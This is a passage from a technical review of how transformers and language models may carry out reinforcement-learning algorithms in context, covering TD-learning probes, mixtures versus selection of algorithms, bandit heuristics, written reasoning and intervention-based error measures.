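V_L = r̂ + γP̂r̂ + (γP̂)²r̂ + … + (γP̂)^(L−1)r̂,

where P̂ is the table of estimated transition probabilities. This is the formula that Zhao and colleagues give for batch TD when each update divides by the number of visits. Each update adds rewards one transition further away. An experimenter could fit a probe at each layer and check whether its values match this sequence. Better values in later layers would be much weaker evidence, because many variables become easier to read there.

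A more direct test would use two chains of states, one reached by choosing "left" and the other by choosing "right", with a reward of 10 in one chain and a reward of 1 at the same distance along the other. The experimenter would then swap the rewards to make a second prompt. Both prompts contain the same words and numbers, so a model can value "left" correctly only by linking it to the reward in its own chain. The experimenter would look for the first layer at which the swap reverses the values of "left" and "right" at the position where the model has to choose.

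The table gives the expected layers if the model needs ten layers to assemble the transitions. The log lists the transition nearest the end of each chain first and the one nearest the start last. The last column shows what happens if the log instead lists each chain once, from start to end.

| Computation | Reward on 1st transition | 2nd | 4th | 8th | Log runs from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
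| One TD update per layer at the stored transitions | 11 | 12 | 14 | 18 | Only a reward on the 1st transition affects the choice |
| Jumps that double in length with each layer | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | Layers stay the same |
| Retrieval of one transition per layer at the choice | 11 | 12 | 14 | 18 | Layers stay the same |

The last column is the most useful for telling TD from step-by-step planning, because a reward horizon that grows with depth would fit both. With a causal mask, the first stored transition cannot receive information about rewards that appear later in the log, whereas a planner that retrieves transitions at the moment of choice can use the whole log. If Llama chose correctly with both orders, that would rule out the TD construction at the stored transitions, but not TD at positions after the log.

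Three other measurements would test the theory more closely.

- **Attention to the same state.** Weighted softmax TD needs heads that match a state with its earlier visits. The experimenter could measure how much of their attention goes to those visits, and whether the value estimates get worse as this share falls.
- **Rewards from similar but unconnected states.** If attention is not fully concentrated, a state's value should first move towards rewards from states with similar names or descriptions, then move back in later layers. Exact planning does not predict this temporary error.
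- **Removal of one layer.** If several layers perform the same update, skipping one should shorten the reward horizon by about one transition. If each layer has a different job, skipping one could damage all the values at once.

Researchers should run these tests with no written reasoning before the answer, because generated steps can take the place of layers.

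## One algorithm, a mixture, or none cleanly

Asking which algorithm a transformer runs assumes that it runs exactly one of the candidates. There are at least four possibilities. Let π(a|D) be the probability that the network picks action a after the log D, and let π_k(a|D) be the probability that algorithm k picks it.

- One algorithm: π(a|D) = π_k(a|D), with the same k for every log.
- Averaging: π(a|D) = Σ w_k π_k(a|D), where the weights w_k are fixed, cannot be negative and add up to 1.
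- Selection: π(a|D) = π_k(D)(a|D), where some feature of the log, such as its length, determines the algorithm k(D).
- None cleanly: the network's choices improve, but no short combination of known algorithms predicts them or how they respond to interventions.

The Q-learning network of Mo and colleagues is a good example of a network that runs one algorithm. They prove that a family of weight settings carries out the same update, so two networks can run the same algorithm with different weights. The direction-following and tagged paths that Fang and Rajan found are closer to the "none cleanly" case, at least if the only candidates are textbook methods.

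### Why an average can look like a switch

Suppose a planner would enter A with probability 0.9 and a Monte Carlo learner with probability 0.2. One network averages these probabilities with equal weights, while another uses Monte Carlo after short logs and planning after long ones.

| Log | Planner | Monte Carlo | Averaging network | Selecting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
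| Long | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by the spread of their results, but not by the overall share of entries. If each block of ten choices uses one kind of log, both networks average 5.5 entries per block, but the standard deviation is 1.6 for the averaging network and 3.7 for the selecting one. An easier method is to read each network's probability for each log separately.

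If a coin toss picks the algorithm on each trial, the formulas for selection and mixture give every log the same probability, so records of separate choices can't distinguish them. If the weights can vary freely from log to log, a mixture can also produce any probability between 0.2 and 0.9. To test whether the network selects an algorithm, we therefore need a rule, stated in advance, for when it switches.

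The result also depends on whether the network averages values or probabilities. The hybrid model of the two-step task combines values and then converts the result into a probability. Under the usual choice rule, log-odds are proportional to value differences. In the example, averaging log-odds gives 0.60, while averaging probabilities gives 0.55. If the planner's probability were 0.99, averaging log-odds would give 0.83 and averaging probabilities would give 0.60.

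Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated both kinds of mixture and found that the weights can be hard to recover. In one simulated bandit, each learner combined the options' values with a tendency to repeat or avoid its last choice. When the true weight on values was 0.1, the range of weights that fit a learner's choices almost equally well was 0.44 wide on average.

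Pooling data from these learners was also misleading. Half of them repeated their last choice 92.5 per cent of the time, and the other half 2.5 per cent. The half that rarely repeated earned more, so in the pooled data high rewards seemed to make learners less likely to repeat a choice. The same could happen if an experimenter pools a language model's runs from prompts that trigger different habits.

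### Competing strategies in prediction tasks

The best evidence that transformers combine strategies comes from networks that predict sequences. These networks receive no rewards and choose no actions, so the results concern prediction, not control.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state of a Markov chain, an MDP without actions or rewards. Each chain had ten states and its own random transition probabilities, and the number of training chains ranged from 4 to 2,048. Four algorithms accounted for the networks' predictions.

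| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses how often each move occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves chains from training | Favours chains with similar state frequencies | Favours chains that make the observed moves likely |
| Estimates from the context alone | Predicts each state at its overall frequency | Predicts from earlier moves out of the current state |

Park and colleagues measured the balance by choosing the weights that minimised the squared difference between the network's predictions and a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions, and the resulting fit was almost perfect.

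A good fit alone does not prove that the network contains four separate computations. But weights fitted on familiar chains also predicted how well the network would do on new ones, including when its performance would get worse. There is also some evidence from inside the network, since the researchers could reconstruct the training chains from its feed-forward neurons when retrieval dominated, but not when estimation from moves dominated.

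The balance between retrieval and estimation depended on the number of training chains and the length of training. Networks trained on few chains mostly retrieved them, while networks trained on many mostly estimated from moves. With a medium number, the network started with retrieval, switched to estimation, and slowly returned to retrieval as training continued. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it estimated from moves, probably because a larger network can memorise more chains.

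Park and colleagues report that context length can also change which algorithm dominates, sometimes abruptly. Their formula for estimation from moves suggests one reason:

estimated probability = (1 + times the move occurred) / (10 + visits to the state).

If a move has a true probability of 0.5, this estimate averages 0.23 after five visits and 0.43 after 50. A network that recognises the chain can predict well much earlier. On an unfamiliar chain, more context improves the estimate, but a network that relies on retrieval can come to assign high probability to the wrong chain. Tests of in-context reinforcement learning should therefore report results for short and long logs separately.

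*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) simplified this to two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the tasks that appeared in training, while the generalising predictor's prior covers every task that could have appeared. Suppose training included only options that pay with probability 0.8 or 0.2, in equal numbers, and a new option has paid six times out of ten. The memorising predictor gives the next payment a probability of 0.76. The generalising predictor, with a uniform prior, gives it 0.58. A network that weighted the two predictors equally would give it 0.67.

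In their theory, the weight on the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C.

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants α and γ describe how fast the advantage accumulates. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the accumulated advantage and the network generalises. If the advantage later exceeds the penalty, the network moves towards memorising. More training tasks raise C, which delays this change. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of C to ΔL would quadruple the delay.

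Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three free parameters across 11 training runs, and the theory explained about 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' predictions on linear regression. It did nearly as well on two other prediction tasks.

However, the weights in this formula depend on training, not on the current context, so the formula describes averaging rather than selection. A Bayesian unsure whether the current task came from training would also lower the weight on memorising as contrary evidence arrived. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model to familiar sequences and left unfamiliar ones, where this difference would matter most, to later work.

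Strategies can also help each other develop. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network that used pure in-context learning for a time, but eventually replaced it with a strategy that combined information from the context with associations stored in its weights. Cooperation between the strategies may have allowed pure in-context learning to appear.

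A transformer trained to choose actions could face a similar trade-off between recognising a training task and learning a new one. But its choices also determine what it observes next, so a small difference in the weights could grow over an episode. None of these three papers tests that.

### Heuristics in language models' choices

Language models in bandit tasks often follow rules that are simpler than any of the four accounts. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandits with ten options. They put random histories in the prompt and repeated the last action up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model copied the most frequent action in 96 per cent of cases, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so in 14 per cent of cases and mostly chose the option with the highest reward among those already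 tried.

Unlike copying, picking the most rewarding option requires an estimate of reward, so the larger model seems to use a different rule rather than a more accurate version of the same one. When Schmied and colleagues had the models try every option first, the largest performed almost as well as UCB, so its main weakness was exploration.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found even more persistent choices in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models had to answer with one token, X or Y, and each option was rewarded 25 per cent of the time. On the first trial they almost always chose X. At the least random setting, they switched after a failure only 3 to 9 per cent of the time. In at least 90 per cent of runs, they chose the same option on 80 or more of the 100 trials.

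Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted a value learner with a fixed learning rate, and its β came out at almost exactly 5, the highest value they allowed. They interpret this as highly deterministic choice. But if a reward counts as 1, an option rewarded a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25. With a β of 5, the learner would have a 22 per cent chance of switching from that option to an untried one worth 0, far more than the models showed. The researchers acknowledge that β may have reached the limit because the value learner is the wrong model, and they suggest adding a tendency to repeat choices.

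A purely greedy learner would also behave this way. Once X has given a reward, its average stays above Y's starting value of 0, so the learner never tries Y. If every choice of X has gone unrewarded, however, a habit would still favour X, while the greedy learner would have no preference.

Other work points to recency instead of repetition. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), an average of 78 to 91 per cent of the models' decisions matched those of a player who relies on the most recent results, although no model followed any of the tested strategies consistently. The differences between two ways of presenting the history were small and inconsistent. A strong response to the latest result is hard to reconcile with the near-indifference to failures in the X–Y task. The tasks and models differ, so neither rule is likely to describe language models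 in general.

Larger models are not always better either. In *TextBandit* (2025), which removed written reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89.2 per cent of the time and Qwen3-8B 37.5 per cent. The larger model kept trying to reason instead of giving a short answer, which may explain part of the gap. *TextBandit* likens the models' method to Thompson sampling, but it describes models sticking with a random early choice, which sounds more like greedy choice.

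A model's probabilities can also change while its choices stay the same. In *S1CogBench* (2026), Minitaur, a smaller relative of Centaur, chose the same option on all 800 trials of a bandit whose better option kept changing, but the probability it gave its chosen option ranged from 0.56 to 0.93. Something in its input therefore affected the probabilities, though not necessarily the rewards. The choices alone would suggest that the model ignores the log.

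A single greedy algorithm produces both very good and very bad episodes, because early luck determines which option it settles on. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found this split in language models trained on bandits, which in any given episode chose the best option either almost always or very rarely. The split therefore doesn't establish that the models were selecting between two algorithms. To show selection, an experimenter would have to give the model identical rewards and change only the feature that supposedly triggers the switch.

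### Written reasoning as a separate place of computation

A model that writes before it answers can carry out an algorithm in its text. Given the eight textbook episodes, it might first write out the calculation of A's certainty-equivalent value, 0.75. The forward pass that produces the final answer then only has to compare 0.75 with the sure payment of 0.5. If the model has to answer immediately, it must do everything in one forward pass and may use a different method.

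Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured the effects of extended reasoning. In their task, one of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Trying a button earns no reward, so the task tests gathering and using evidence rather than full reinforcement learning.

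The researchers separated two kinds of loss. Inference loss is the success a player gives up by not naming the button that is most probable given its own evidence. Sampling loss is the success it gives up by gathering worse evidence than an optimal player would. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 percentage points and sampling loss by 3.0.

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of memory to the choices. In one game, the evidence first favoured button C and later button A. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b stayed with C at low reasoning effort, as if early evidence counted more, but moved to A at high effort. Its activations moved the same way. Linear probes predicted its choices accurately at either effort level, but a probe trained at one level failed at the other. The model may represent its choice differently when it reasons more, but the text at the measured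 positions also differed, which could explain the failure. These results are correlational.

A model may write out one algorithm but choose actions as if it were following another. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma 2 model to write out UCB, calculate its values and act on them. The model correctly identified the option with the highest UCB value in 87 per cent of cases. In those cases, it chose that option only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it acted greedily, taking the best option among those already tried.

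An experimenter could test whether the final forward pass uses the written value of A or recalculates it from the log by editing each separately. One prompt would keep the log but change the written value from 0.75 to 0.25. Another would keep the written value but change the log so that A is worth 0.25. If only the first edit changes the choice, the forward pass relies on the written value. If only the second does, it recalculates from the log. If both do, it combines the two, and the sizes of the effects show how much it relies on each.

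### Measuring a partial match

"None cleanly" is hard to test with yes-or-no questions, because every real network departs a little from every algorithm. Chen and colleagues' networks, for example, matched Thompson sampling in regret but failed finer tests of posterior sampling. A graded measure asks how accurately an algorithm predicts the effects of interventions. Xie uses

E = average of ½ Σ |Δπ_model(a) − Δπ_true(a)|,

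where Δπ is the change in an action's probability after an intervention and the sum runs over actions. An error of zero means that the model responds exactly as the true process does.

Xie trained networks to predict the choices of simulated learners whose algorithms he knew. He then replaced each learner's past rewards with another learner's while keeping the past choices. In one bandit task, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B predicted choices better than a simple value learner did, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.39 against 0.56. But its error in responding to the swapped rewards was larger, at 0.54 against 0.41. Much about past rewards can be inferred from past choices, so the network could predict well without responding strongly to the rewards. In a second task, Llama was better on both measures. Accurate choice predictions therefore don't establish whether rewards affect a network's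 predictions as they affect the learner's choices.

Each algorithm is a model of how the transformer learns in context. The next table shows how three edits to the eight textbook episodes change the probability of entering A, in percentage points, with a sure payment of 0.5 and β = 4. The two networks in the table are invented.

| Edit to the log | Planner | Monte Carlo | Equal average | Network 1 | Network 2 |
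|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that start in B never pay | −61 | 0 | −31 | −50 | −10 |
| The A episode pays 1 at B | +9 | +76 | +42 | +15 | −20 |
| A ends the game at once | −61 | 0 | −31 | −45 | +25 |

For Network 1, the average error is 11 points for the planner, 52 for Monte Carlo and 20 for an equal average of the two. Predicting no change gives an error of 37, so the planner is a useful but imperfect description of this network. For Network 2, predicting no change gives an error of 18, while the planner, Monte Carlo and their average all have errors above 43. No other weighting of the two algorithms brings the error below about 40.

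Network 1's remaining error could come from a mixture or from a planner with a different β. Giving the planner a weight of 0.9 and Monte Carlo 0.1 lowers the error to about 5, but a pure planner with β = 3 lowers it to about 4. A new edit would distinguish these explanations by changing the A episode's reward to 1 and one of the other six rewards of 1 to 0. B would still lead to a reward of 1 six times out of eight, so a planner with any β predicts no change, while the mixture predicts a rise of about 8 points.

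The experimenter also needs to measure how much the network's responses vary when the same log is reworded without changing its content. This variation gives an estimate of the error that even a correct algorithm would leave. "None cleanly" becomes a testable claim if the responses vary little but every candidate, including mixtures and stated switching rules, has a much larger error on interventions not used for fitting. The claim would still cover only the candidates tested, since someone could later propose a better one.

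Xie warns against converting such errors into a percentage of the mechanism recovered, partly because an intervention's true effect can be very small. His measure covers only changes to the input, and these cannot distinguish algorithms that compute the same values, such as batch TD and certainty equivalence. But the calculation also works for activation swaps if the experimenter gets each candidate algorithm's prediction by making the same change in it.
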